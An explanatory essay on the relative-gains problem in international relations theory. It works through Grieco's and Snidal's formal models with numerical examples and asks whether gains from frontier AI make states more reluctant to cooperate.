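# When Relative Gains Block Cooperation Between States: The Formal Conditions and Frontier AI

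## The dispute over relative gains, and why AI reopens it

In international relations theory, the relative-gains problem is that a state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it because the agreement would benefit another state more. Through the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars argued about how often this happens and why, mostly with trade and arms control in mind, and several built formal models of it. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence.

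Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a deal. If both sign and keep it, A gains 25 and B gains 60 (in, say, billions of dollars a year). Without a deal, each gets 0. An economist advising A would probably tell it to sign, since 25 is more than 0. But B would gain 35 more than A, and A may worry about what B will do with the extra 35. If B spends it on its army, A could in a few years face demands that it can't refuse. If A lost more than 25 by meeting them, it would have been better off with no deal.

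A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement, compared with having no agreement. Here A's absolute gain, *a*, is 25, and B's, *b*, is 60. A relative gain is the difference between one state's absolute gain and another's. The gap *b* − *a*, here 35, is the partner's lead.

### Promises without an enforcer

A's worry would be odd inside a country. If two firms split a profit 25 to 60, the poorer one doesn't expect the richer one to attack it, because there are courts and police. States live under international anarchy, which means that no authority above them enforces their promises or protects them from each other. Kenneth Oye argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that a state under anarchy cannot guarantee that it will keep its word, because it cannot hand ultimate control over itself to anyone else. This doesn't make international politics chaotic. Oye points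 out that states under anarchy have agreed to arms control and tariff truces, as well as engaging in arms races and trade wars.

That alone can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Oye's version, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

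The 25/60 deal has the same structure if each state can gain more by cheating. Suppose A could get 40 by cheating while B complied, B could get 80 by cheating while A complied, and the complying state would lose 10 in either case.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps the deal** | A 25, B 60 | A −10, B 80 |
| **A cheats** | A 40, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 25 by keeping it and 40 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets −10 by keeping the deal and 0 by cheating. So A does better by cheating either way. The same is true of B, which gets 80 instead of 60 by cheating if A keeps the deal, and 0 instead of −10 if A cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 0, although both would prefer the top-left cell, where both keep the deal.

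### Waltz, Axelrod and Keohane, Grieco

Realists hold that anarchy pushes states to put security and power first, and they tend to be pessimistic about cooperation. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of his generation, gave a reason for this pessimism that doesn't depend on cheating. He wrote that a state that feels insecure has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. The 25/60 deal, at 2.4 to one, is slightly worse for A than Waltz's example.

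Neoliberal institutionalists accepted that states live under anarchy but replied that they could often cooperate anyway, with some help from international institutions. Their main argument relied on repeated interaction. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984; 2006 edition) described computer tournaments in which strategies played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other repeatedly. The most robust strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) made a related case about states and institutions, and Axelrod and Keohane wrote a joint article on cooperation under anarchy in 1985.

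James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives spy satellites as an example of how this works between states. Each side leaves the other's satellites alone because if it shot one down, the other would shoot down one of its own in return. The threat works only if the "shadow of the future" is long enough, meaning that both states expect to keep dealing with each other and care about those future dealings. Institutions can help by making the dealings regular and compliance easier to see.

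We can check this for the 25/60 deal. Suppose that A and B face the table above every year, that a single act of cheating ends the deal for good, and that each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. If A cheats now, it gets 40 and then nothing. If both states keep the deal, A gets 25 + 25*d* + 25*d*² + …, which adds up to 25/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is better for A if *d* is above 0.375. B gets 80 from cheating and 60/(1 − *d*) from keeping the deal, so its threshold is 0.25. If both governments value next year at least half as much as this year, neither has a reason to cheat on a partner that it expects to comply.

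Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, thought that this addressed the wrong worry. In lines Grieco quotes in his notes, Keohane proposed to start from realist assumptions and show that realism's "characteristic pessimism" did not follow. Grieco objected that these were not the realists' assumptions, because the states in the institutionalist models care only about their own payoffs, while Waltz's states also care about what other states gain. Arthur Stein, who had written on international regimes from the institutionalist side, had more or less conceded this, describing his own absolute-gains assumption as "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest."

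Grieco's notes also quote Ernst Haas, a theorist of European integration, who wrote in 1968 that Western European governments argued less about slices of the pie and more about "increasing the overall size of the pastry." The 25/60 deal does increase the total, by 85, but Waltz was asking how the gains are divided.

According to an online summary of the article, *Grieco: Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (2008), institutionalists think the trouble with anarchy is that nobody enforces treaties, while realists think it is that nobody can guarantee a state that another won't try to destroy it. Grieco accepted that cheating matters, but he also wanted to include a penalty for the partner's larger gain, and he wrote a formula for it.

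### What repetition leaves unsolved

The fear of being cheated and the fear of a gap are easy to confuse because either can make A reject the same agreement, but they concern different cells. A state that fears cheating is worried about the top-right cell, where it complies, B doesn't, and it loses 10. Inspections, credible retaliation and a long future all help with that. A state that fears the gap is worried about the top-left cell, where both states comply. Even perfect inspections wouldn't ease this fear, because the gap arises when B complies in full and gains 60.

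Repetition over a long future removes the temptation to cheat, but it can also widen the gap. After ten years of compliance, A has collected 250 and B has collected 600, a gap of 350. This assumes that the gains last and that A finds no way to catch up, and both assumptions could easily be false.

This is hard to see in the usual classroom version of the game, because its payoffs are symmetric. In the table in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay by a teacher of international relations, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so both do better by cooperating. But their losses are equal in both cases, so someone could play the game many times without having to consider Waltz's question.

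If A cares enough about the gap between its payoff and B's, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires both sides to prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. A state that would rather both get 0 than get 25 itself while its rival gets 60 doesn't have that preference. Oye calls this situation Deadlock. Institutions can't help here because there is no mutual benefit to secure. He repeats advice from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, to check whether a conflict is a Deadlock before asking why the states missed their common interest. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because A's refusal looks the same from outside whether A expected B to cheat or expected B to comply and grow strong.

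Plain greed can produce the same refusal. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with a bargaining problem, in which both sides prefer several possible treaties to none but disagree about which is best. For instance, A might hold out for a treaty in which B pays it 17.5, leaving each with 42.5, just because 42.5 is more than 25. Although a long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce, Fearon's model suggests that it can also make one harder to reach, because a better share is worth more if it lasts, which encourages states to hold out for it.

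One way to tell whether A is greedy or fears the gap is to suppose B offers to destroy 35 of its own gain and give A nothing extra, which leaves each side with 25. If A fears the gap, it should now be happy to sign, but if it is greedy, it has no reason to care about the offer.

This also shows that a lopsided deal can still be workable. If B can compensate A, and A can trust B to keep paying, the two states may be able to close the gap and keep the whole 85. The relative-gains problem is most serious when the gains are hard to divide or transfer.

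### Frontier AI and decisive advantage

Much of the dispute treated the pursuit of absolute or relative gains as something like a trait that states either have or lack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* recounts Robert Powell's criticism that both camps had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state minds a gap in gains depends on how dangerous its situation is, so its degree of concern needs to be explained, not assumed. Anarchy alone can't explain why that concern varies, because anarchy is constant. The United States has dealt with both Canada and the Soviet Union under anarchy, but it compared warhead counts only with the Soviet Union.

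Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One such system might write commercial software, speed up scientific research and help to plan a military operation. A state that gains from selling more wheat has to tax that gain and then buy weapons with it, and much of it is lost along the way. If the state gains better AI, that AI may already be of military use. AI systems can also help to build their successors, so a lead might grow without any further help from the deal. If the gap of 35 grew by a fifth each year, it would be about 87 after five years. But a lead can also shrink as others copy, buy, steal or rediscover what the leader has, and the speed at which this happens is called the catch-up rate. If the gap shrank by a fifth each year, only about 11 would be left after five years. A should probably sign if the gap will shrink like this, but might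 be right to refuse if it will grow.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A nuclear-armed rival that is far behind in everything else can still threaten to destroy cities, so the leader would have to be able to find or intercept nearly all of the rival's warheads, or stop their use in some other way. It is far from obvious that AI could give any state such a lead.

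But even the possibility of a decisive advantage, besides making the gap more frightening, weakens repetition as a remedy for cheating, because that remedy depends on there being a next round. As the same essay observes, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier example, state A values next year half as much as this year and so has no reason to cheat. If A comes to think there is a 30% chance each year that B will win outright and the dealings will end, its effective weight on next year falls from 0.5 to 0.35. That is below the threshold of 0.375, so cheating becomes the better choice, even before counting what A would lose if B won.

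The question is which conditions make relative gains outweigh absolute ones, and whether the gains from frontier AI meet them. In the formal models, the answer depends on three quantities. The first is how readily a gap converts into power over the state that is behind. The second is the number of states that matter. Oye noted that cooperation in general gets harder as more states take part, whereas Duncan Snidal found that concern for relative gains does less damage when there are more than two competitors. The third is the cost of using force, because in Powell's model a gap endangers A only if B could gain by fighting. Grieco's formula, which predates Snidal's and Powell's models, combines everything that makes a state mind a gap into a single number.

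## Grieco's model: a penalty for the partner's larger gain

Grieco's formula depends on a distinction between payoffs and utility. A payoff is what a state receives, in dollars or some other unit, and utility is how much the state values the whole outcome. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites earlier books by Anatol Rapoport and Michael Taylor for this distinction in a note. In the institutionalist models the two are the same, but in Grieco's model a state's utility is its payoff minus a penalty if the partner receives more.

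With *a* and *b* again standing for the two states' gains, A's utility is

*U* = *a* − *k*(*b* − *a*)

The first term is A's absolute gain. The bracket is B's lead, and *k*, the sensitivity coefficient, is how much utility A loses for each unit of that lead. If A gains more than B, the bracket is negative and A's utility goes up. If *k* is 0, A cares only about its own gain, as the institutionalists assumed. Their theory is a special case of the formula, which fits Grieco's claim that realism specifies a wider range of constraints on cooperation than institutionalism does.

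For the 25/60 deal, A's utility is 25 − 35*k*, and having no deal is worth 0.

| *k* | A's utility from the deal | A's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | Sign |
| 0.2 | 18 | Sign |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Sign |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Sign |
| 1 | −10 | Refuse |

A should sign if *k* is below 25/35, or about 0.71, and refuse if *k* is higher. For any deal that favours B, the threshold is *a*/(*b* − *a*).

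This threshold depends only on the ratio of the gains. If B gains twice as much as A, as in Waltz's example, A should refuse if *k* is above 1. At three to one the threshold falls to 0.5, and if B gains only a tenth more than A, it rises to 10. A deal worth 250 to A and 600 to B has the same threshold as one worth 25 and 60. So the gap of 350 that builds up over ten years doesn't in itself give A a reason to change its mind, because A's own gains have grown in proportion. A realist might have reason to reject this, since a gap of 350 might pay for a war that a gap of 35 couldn't, in which case A should mind it more than ten times as much.

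A also has to know what B will gain. If *k* is 0.6, A should sign when it expects B to gain 60 but refuse when it expects B to gain 67, so a modest error by A's economists could change its decision. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the 1990 book in which Grieco developed the model, lists the "politics of metrics", or how states settle on a standard way to measure gains, as a topic for further research.

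### A deal that fails without cheating

Grieco also used the formula to amend the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose *k* is 1 for both states. In the earlier table, A could get 40 and B could get 80 by cheating on a partner that complied. Replacing each payoff in that table with its utility under the formula gives a different game.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps the deal** | A −10, B 95 | A −100, B 170 |
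| **A cheats** | A 90, B −60 | A 0, B 0 |

A now prefers mutual cheating (the bottom-right cell), where it gets 0, to mutual compliance (the top-left cell), where it gets −10. For A, this is what Oye called Deadlock. B still prefers mutual compliance to mutual cheating, but it can't have a deal without A's agreement.

Now suppose that inspectors make cheating impossible. Then either both states comply or there is no deal. A gets −10 if both comply and 0 if there is no deal, so it refuses.

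A *k* above 0 makes the deal harder to enforce, even when it is too small to make A refuse. With *k* at 0, A has no reason to cheat as long as it values next year's payoff at more than 0.375 of this year's. With *k* at 0.5, A's utility from mutual compliance drops from 25 to 7.5 a year, while its utility from cheating a compliant partner rises from 40 to 65, because A now also values its lead over B. A then complies only if it values next year's payoff at 0.885 or more of this year's. Even a *k* of 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.52, which is too high for a government that values next year half as much as this one. The fear of a gap can therefore make A more likely to cheat on a deal it would still accept, and someone who saw the deal collapse after a violation could easily conclude that only cheating was to blame.

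Under the formula, B can make the deal acceptable to A by compensating it. Each unit B pays A shrinks the gap by two, because A gains one and B loses one. With *k* at 1, a payment of about 3.3 is enough to make A willing to sign. If B pays 5, the split becomes 30 to 55, A's utility is 5, and B's is 80, so both prefer the deal to no deal. A larger *k* requires a larger payment, but never more than 17.5, which makes the two gains equal. Knowt gives the example of the European Monetary System, where Ireland and Italy received subsidies to join an arrangement led by the German mark.

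### What makes a state more sensitive

Grieco expected *k* to vary across states and deals. It should be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary rather than an ally, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. A state whose relative power is declining should have a higher *k* than one whose relative power is rising. *k* should also be higher when states can easily turn the gains into capabilities, meaning the military, economic and other resources a state can use to get its way.

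A could therefore accept the same 25/60 split in one case and reject it in another. If A and B are allies lowering tariffs on furniture, *k* might be 0.3, and A's utility would be 14.5. If they are rivals sharing missile technology, *k* might be 1.5, and A's utility would be −27.5. (These values of *k* are illustrative.) The outcome is harder to predict when the conditions conflict, as when a declining state negotiates with an old ally over a dual-use technology, because Grieco lists the conditions without giving them weights.

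He did at first think that *k* could never fall to zero. A state with nobody to protect it from attack depends on its own capabilities for security, and because an ally can become an enemy, it has some reason to be wary even of its friends. Lieshout (1992) notes in *Neo-institutional realism* that the 1988 article put *k* above zero even between allies, while the 1990 book claimed this only for "virtually all" cooperative relationships and made an exception for allies facing clear, immediate threats.

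Either version is a fairly weak claim. A *k* of 0.01 is above zero, but at that value A would refuse only if B gained more than 101 times as much as A did. To show that relative gains often block cooperation, Grieco needed *k* to be large in many cases, and the argument from anarchy doesn't establish that.

### States that fear falling behind

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". They are positionalists because they care about their position relative to others, and defensive because they want to avoid falling behind, not to get as far ahead as possible. Their fundamental goal, in a phrase that Lieshout quotes, is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities."

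The formula doesn't quite describe a defensive positionalist. Suppose A can choose between a deal that gives each side 25 and a deal that gives A 20 and B 5. A doesn't fall behind in either case, so a defensive positionalist should take the first deal, which gives it more. But if *k* is 1, the formula gives A a utility of 25 from the first deal and 35 from the second. A would give up 5 of its own gain to deny B 20, which looks more like a drive for dominance than self-defence.

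Grieco wrote that gaps in a state's favour add to its utility but that, "more importantly", gaps in its partner's favour subtract from it. This suggests a smaller coefficient for being ahead than for being behind, but the formula uses the same one for both. The simplest fix is to count the gap only when the partner is ahead. A's verdict on the 25/60 deal doesn't change, because B is ahead there anyway, but A no longer gains utility from B's losses when A cheats. With *k* at 0.5, the weight A has to put on next year falls from 0.885 to about 0.81, which is still more than twice the original 0.375.

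The defensive motive also affects how states should design agreements. A state that fears only cheating wants firm, lasting commitments, while one that fears a gap in gains also wants a way out in case the gap grows. Knowt reports that Grieco advises balancing firm obligations with escape clauses and giving disadvantaged partners a say in correcting the imbalance. Such terms might persuade a nervous state to sign, but a government that can leave whenever it dislikes the distribution of gains can also use the escape clause as an excuse to cheat.

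### Lieshout's objections

Robert Lieshout accepted the realist premises and liked the idea of a sensitivity coefficient, but thought Grieco had used it badly. Under Grieco's verbal rule, a state will decline an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain relatively more. One of Lieshout's objections was that a state should compare the arrangement with what it expects to happen otherwise. A state might hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction. The rule also fails in the other direction, since a state may gain more than its partner and still prefer the status quo.

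In the alliance case, suppose that a third state is about to invade A, at a cost to A of 100, and that an alliance with B would prevent this and bring B 150. Compared with its position today, A gains nothing from the alliance and B gains 150, so A refuses at any *k* above zero. Compared with what will happen without an alliance, A gains 100, and it signs if *k* is below 2. Using this second baseline solves most of the problem, but if *k* is 3, A still refuses under the formula, accepting an invasion now so that B won't be able to threaten it later. That makes little sense if A minds the gap because it wants to survive, and the exception for immediate threats in Grieco's 1990 book looks like a way to handle such cases.

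Baselines are harder to agree on in real cases. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* discusses the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. The essay counts the agreement as a relative loss for India because India got less than it wanted. But if India had refused to sign, China would presumably have held the same land, and by that baseline India lost no territory by signing. Anyone applying Grieco's formula would have to choose between these baselines first.

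Lieshout's other main objection is that the formula contradicts the verbal rule. In his example, the 25/60 deal, A should refuse under the verbal rule because 60 is more than 25. But if *k* is 0.7, A's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so A should sign. Grieco introduced *k* to show that cooperation is harder than the institutionalists thought, yet it makes A more willing to cooperate than the verbal rule did. The difference is clearest when the gap is small. If A gains 25 and B gains 26, A should refuse under the verbal rule, but under the formula it should sign unless *k* is above 25.

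Lieshout concluded that the formula doesn't adequately represent the realist view. He is right about the contradiction, but it seems more sensible to keep the formula and drop the rule. Hardly any government would turn down 25 because its partner was getting 26, and in the 1990 book Grieco wrote that states decline when gaps "substantially favor partners." Without the rule, realists can no longer infer refusal from a gap alone, because the gap and *k* must both be large enough.

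Lieshout also proposed that *k* depends on the difference in power between the two states, which Grieco's list omits. If A is far stronger than B, a small addition to B's strength doesn't threaten A, and B will be reluctant to provoke A. If they are nearly equal, either may see any addition to the other's strength as a threat. So *k* should be highest between near-equals that are close to each other, geographically or politically. The claim about weak states is doubtful, and Lieshout himself cites Snidal's contrary assumption that the smaller state in a pair will worry more about relative gains. Lieshout further argued that successful institutions reduce *k* over time, because states that have specialised within them have sunk costs and become more concerned with their own payoffs. If so, a deal that A barely accepts at first could be secure twenty years later.

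### Why a zero-sum world can't be tragic

As *k* grows, A's own gain matters less to its decision, and in the limit only the gap counts. The two states are then playing a zero-sum game, in which anything good for one is equally bad for the other. This limiting case leaves out the tragedy that realists often see in international politics, where states that only want to be safe end up in arms races and wars that leave all of them worse off. Fearon (2018) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that a purely zero-sum world can't be tragic, because both sides can't lose at once.

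In Fearon's own model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Suppose A and B each spend 20 on weapons that cancel each other out. Each is 20 poorer, but the gap between them is unchanged. If they cared only about the gap, a treaty that saved them both the money would be worth nothing to them.

Anyone who thinks anarchy leaves states worse off must therefore assume that states also care about absolute gains. In Grieco's formula, they do for any finite *k*. When *k* is 1, both states prefer the 30/55 split to no deal, so both lose something if B can't find a way to pay A the 5. If they cared only about the gap between their gains, no payment could make both better off, because any relative advantage A won back would come from B.

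Following Harrison Wagner, the essay on absolute and relative gains argues that states fight over divisible goods, that dividing such a good is always zero-sum, and that any later benefit is a dividend, not an absolute gain. This is a fair description of the land along a border, but it leaves out what both countries may save by sending their armies home once they have settled the border. Those savings belong in *a* and *b*.

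### Assuming *k* or explaining it

Powell's complaint that both camps assumed what they should have explained applies directly to Grieco's *k*. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* supports it with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by their markets rather than their desires. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell set out to do the same for states and derived their sensitivity to gaps from whether the losses from using force are low enough to make it worthwhile.

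If *k* can take any value, the model fits whatever A decides. If A refuses the 25/60 deal, its *k* must have been above 0.71, and if A signs, its *k* must have been below. Someone who infers *k* from A's decision can't then use it to explain that decision. The essay adds that if the two camps disagree about which preferences to assume, they will never settle their dispute by looking at what states do.

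Grieco has a reasonable reply to part of this objection, because his list of what raises *k* yields a prediction. If two deals offer the same split, a state should be more willing to accept the one with an ally than the one with a rival. A scholar can therefore rank the cases before looking at the results, as Grieco tried to do with trade negotiations. But the list can't be used to tell whether *k* is 0.6 or 0.8 in a given case, and the state would accept the 25/60 deal at 0.6 but reject it at 0.8.

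He also doubted that force could account for all of *k*. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange between the three, he called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored important additional sources of sensitivity. One plausible source is bargaining power, which Knowt's notes list alongside military power as something a partner could later gain from its advantage. If A comes to depend on B's technology, B may be able to dictate terms in the next trade negotiation, even if neither government is thinking about war. A model in which gaps matter only through fighting would set A's *k* at zero here, even though A has good reason to care about the gap.

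## Snidal's model: how the number of states changes the answer

Grieco's formula covers only two states. With more states, A might lose ground to B by signing a deal but gain ground on everyone else. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation when two states compete, but found that they impede it much less when there are more. He concluded that relative gains couldn't support the realists' general pessimism, though they might affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

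Snidal's model gives each state a relative-gains weight, *r*, between 0 and 1. This is the share of the state's concern that goes to relative gains, and the remaining 1 − *r* goes to absolute gains. With two states, A's utility from a deal is

*U* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(*a* − *b*) = *a* − *rb*

The 25/60 deal is therefore worth 25 − 60*r* to A, which should sign if *r* is below 25/60, or about 0.42.

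This is Grieco's formula, rescaled. His *a* − *k*(*b* − *a*) equals (1 + *k*)*a* − *kb*. Dividing by 1 + *k* doesn't change which outcomes A prefers, and it leaves *a* minus *k*/(1 + *k*) times *b*, so *r* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1 corresponds to an *r* of 0.5, and a *k* of 3 to an *r* of 0.75. Grieco's threshold of 0.71 for the 25/60 deal becomes 0.42 in Snidal's model, so the two models agree about whether A should sign. Snidal's *r* is also no better explained than Grieco's *k*.

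### How other games become a Prisoner's Dilemma

Some problems between states start out as assurance games rather than Prisoner's Dilemmas. In an assurance game, each side needs only assurance that the other will cooperate. Suppose two states would both be safer if they scrapped a certain weapon. Each wants to scrap it if the other does, but neither wants to be the only one without it. Say that each gets 4 if both scrap the weapon and 2 if both keep it. If only one keeps it, that state gets 3 and the other gets 1.

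Now let both states care about relative gains, with *r* at 0.5. Each state's utility is its own payoff minus half of the other's.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Utility when *r* is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both scrap the weapon | 4 | 2 |
| It alone keeps the weapon | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both keep the weapon | 2 | 1 |
| It alone scraps the weapon | 1 | −0.5 |

Keeping the weapon is now the better choice whatever the other state does, yet both states would still rather both scrap their weapons than both keep them. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, which happens with these payoffs once *r* exceeds one third.

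Other games can also become a Prisoner's Dilemma as *r* rises. In Chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but a clash is the worst outcome for both. If winning is worth 4, backing down together 3, backing down alone 2 and clashing 1, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* passes one third. Even a game in which cooperating is always the better choice can become a Prisoner's Dilemma if *r* is high enough. Snidal accepted that relative gains give theorists a good reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least with two states.

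In all these examples the two sides gain equally from cooperating, so neither falls behind if both comply. The examples therefore become a Prisoner's Dilemma, which repetition can still solve, rather than the Deadlock that a high *r* produces in the 25/60 deal.

Snidal also found that relative gains have much less effect if the original game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. One way to see why is to calculate how much weight a state must put on next year to keep cooperating, as for the 25/60 deal. The table compares the assurance game above with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has the same four payoffs in the usual order: 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for being the victim.

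| *r* | Weight needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Weight needed in the assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

A government that values next year half as much as this one will break the Prisoner's Dilemma agreement at any *r* above zero, but will keep the assurance agreement until *r* passes 0.6. In the assurance game, there is no temptation to cheat when *r* is below one third, and just above that the temptation is small compared with what cheating would destroy. At very high values of *r* the two columns get closer, so starting in an assurance game gives little protection to states that care almost only about their relative position.

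### Adding a third state and a fourth

With more than two states, A has to decide whom to compare itself with. The simplest assumption is that all *n* states are equal in size, equally threatening to one another, and that A compares its gain with the average gain of the other *n* − 1. If A and B sign a deal and nobody else's payoff changes, that average is *b*/(*n* − 1), and A's utility is

*U* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*[*a* − *b*/(*n* − 1)] = *a* − *rb*/(*n* − 1)

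When *n* is 2, this is the two-state formula. With more states, A's concern about B's gain is inversely proportional to the number of other states.

| Number of states | A's utility from the 25/60 deal | A should sign if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 − 60*r* | *r* is below 0.42 |
| 3 | 25 − 30*r* | *r* is below 0.83 |
| 4 | 25 − 20*r* | always |
| 10 | 25 − 6.7*r* | always |

The result for four states holds even if *r* is 1 and A cares only about its position. By signing, A falls 35 behind B but moves 25 ahead of each of C and D. Its gains on C and D total 50, more than the 35 it loses to B.

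A can sign at any *r* below 1 if there are at least 1 + *b*/*a* states, so more lopsided deals require more states. Three states are enough for the two-to-one split that worried Waltz, but a ten-to-one split would require eleven.

Additional states also make deals easier to enforce, because A benefits less from cheating B when B is only one of several competitors. In the earlier example with *k* at 0.5 (an *r* of one third), A had to value next year at least 0.885 times as much as this year to keep the 25/60 deal. This minimum falls to 0.64 with three states and 0.55 with four.

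This is consistent with Oye's point that cooperation gets harder as more states take part. He was concerned with states that must all join and keep an agreement. In the formula above, only A and B have to do that, and the additional states are competitors outside the agreement.

### What A loses by refusing

The outsiders may also be making deals of their own. Suppose there are four states, and any two of them can sign a deal worth 25 to each. If they all sign with one another, each collects 75. If A stays out because it fears falling behind, the other three still sign among themselves and collect 50 each, which puts A 50 behind each of them. With only two states, refusing would have kept A level with its only competitor.

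A's refusal also doesn't hold B back if B can get the same deal from another state. Suppose there are three states, and C will accept the 25/60 deal if A turns it down. Then if A refuses, it gets nothing, while C gets 25 and B still gets 60. A's utility from refusing is −42.5*r*, compared with 25 − 30*r* from signing, so signing is better at every value of *r*.

So a larger number of states can help cooperation in two ways. More competitors dilute A's concern about B, and more suppliers make it pointless for A to refuse. Either effect can occur without the other, since there could be many suppliers and only one rival worth fearing, or several rivals and a single supplier.

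### When one rival matters more than the rest

In the 1993 exchange published by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. A realist can dispute the equal-states formula because states differ enormously in size and don't worry about all other states equally. In 1960, for example, the United States worried more about the Soviet Union's gains than about Belgium's or Peru's. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

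The formula needs only a small change to allow for uneven threats. Let *s* be the share of A's concern about other states that falls on B. Then a deal with B is worth

*U* = *a* − *rsb*

If all the states are equal, *s* is 1/(*n* − 1), as before. But if 90% of A's concern is about B, the 25/60 deal is worth 25 − 54*r* to A, and A should refuse if *r* is above 0.46. That limit is only slightly higher than the two-state limit of 0.42, and it is the same whether the other 10% is spread over one state or two hundred. Adding a state makes A more willing to cooperate with B only if it reduces the share of A's concern that is about B.

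Each value of *s* gives the same answer as a world of 1 + 1/*s* equal states. When *s* is 0.9, that number is about 2.1, so A can be in nearly the same position in a world of two hundred states as in a world of two. Snidal's general result and the realist objection are compatible. More states weaken the effect of relative gains if they spread A's concern more widely, but they may not do so.

Uneven threats also make A more willing to deal with everyone except B. Suppose 1% of A's concern is about C. A deal that gives A 25 and C 60 is worth 25 − 0.6*r* to A, so A should sign it however much it cares about position. The more A cares about its position relative to B, the more it should value deals that strengthen A but not B. This fits Snidal's suggestion that relative gains may shape the pattern of cooperation, since here they stop A from signing with its main rival but not from signing the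 same deal with others.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, gave further reasons to think that states would worry less about unequal gains in a world of several great powers. One is that when alliances shift easily, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting economic cooperation, because the state it weakens today might be the ally it needs in ten years. This argument is much weaker if the main rivalry is so fixed that neither side can imagine an alliance.

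Liberman also pointed out that economic conflict can make a threat worse. The formulas so far set A's payoff from refusing a deal at zero. If refusal makes B hostile and lowers that payoff to −10, A should sign if 25 − 54*r* is above −10. The limit on *r* rises from 0.46 to 0.65. A government that worries about what B will do with an extra 60 should also worry about the hostility that refusing could provoke.

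### Percentages, and states that break apart

Mosher (2003) also challenged Snidal's result in *Relative Gains Concerns When the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that existing work on the number of states relied on two inaccurate assumptions. He held instead that states care about percentage gains, not absolute amounts, and that new states usually appear because an old one breaks up. After correcting both assumptions, he found that concerns about relative gains can often continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows.

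For example, suppose A and B each have an economy of 1,000. The 25/60 deal raises A's economy by 2.5% and B's by 6%, so its utility to A, in percentage points, is 2.5 − 6*r*, and the limit on *r* is still 0.42. Now suppose B splits into two equal states, each with an economy of 500 and half of the old deal to offer. If A signs with one of them, A gains 12.5, or 1.25%, and its partner gains 30, or 6% of its smaller economy. The other state gains nothing, so the two gain 3% on average. A's utility is then 1.25 − 3*r*, and the limit on *r* is still 0.42.

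If A had compared absolute amounts, the breakup would have raised the limit to 0.83. When A compares percentages, the limit stays the same because A's own gain is now half as large, which exactly offsets the dilution from having one more state. The limit also stays the same if B breaks into five or ten pieces. Mosher used his model to predict how a breakup such as the Soviet Union's, or a merger such as the European Union, would change the chances of cooperation.

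Measuring gains in percentages also changes which state is likely to object. Suppose A's economy is 1,000, B's is 200, and a deal would give each of them 25. A would grow by 2.5% and B by 12.5%, so if only the two of them compete, A should refuse when *r* is above 0.2, while B should sign at any *r*. The larger state can therefore object to an equal split because it lets the smaller one catch up.

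People who work on AI usually compare systems in multiples, such as ten times as much computing power, so Mosher's percentages seem to suit AI. His point about breakups seems less relevant, because a new AI power would probably be an existing state that had built data centres and trained its own models, which would leave the old rivals as large as before.

### Agreements whose benefits spread

Snidal's result also depends on outsiders gaining nothing from the deal. If a treaty gives A 25 and every other state 60, the others gain an average of 60 however many there are. A's utility is then 25 − 60*r*, the same as with two states.

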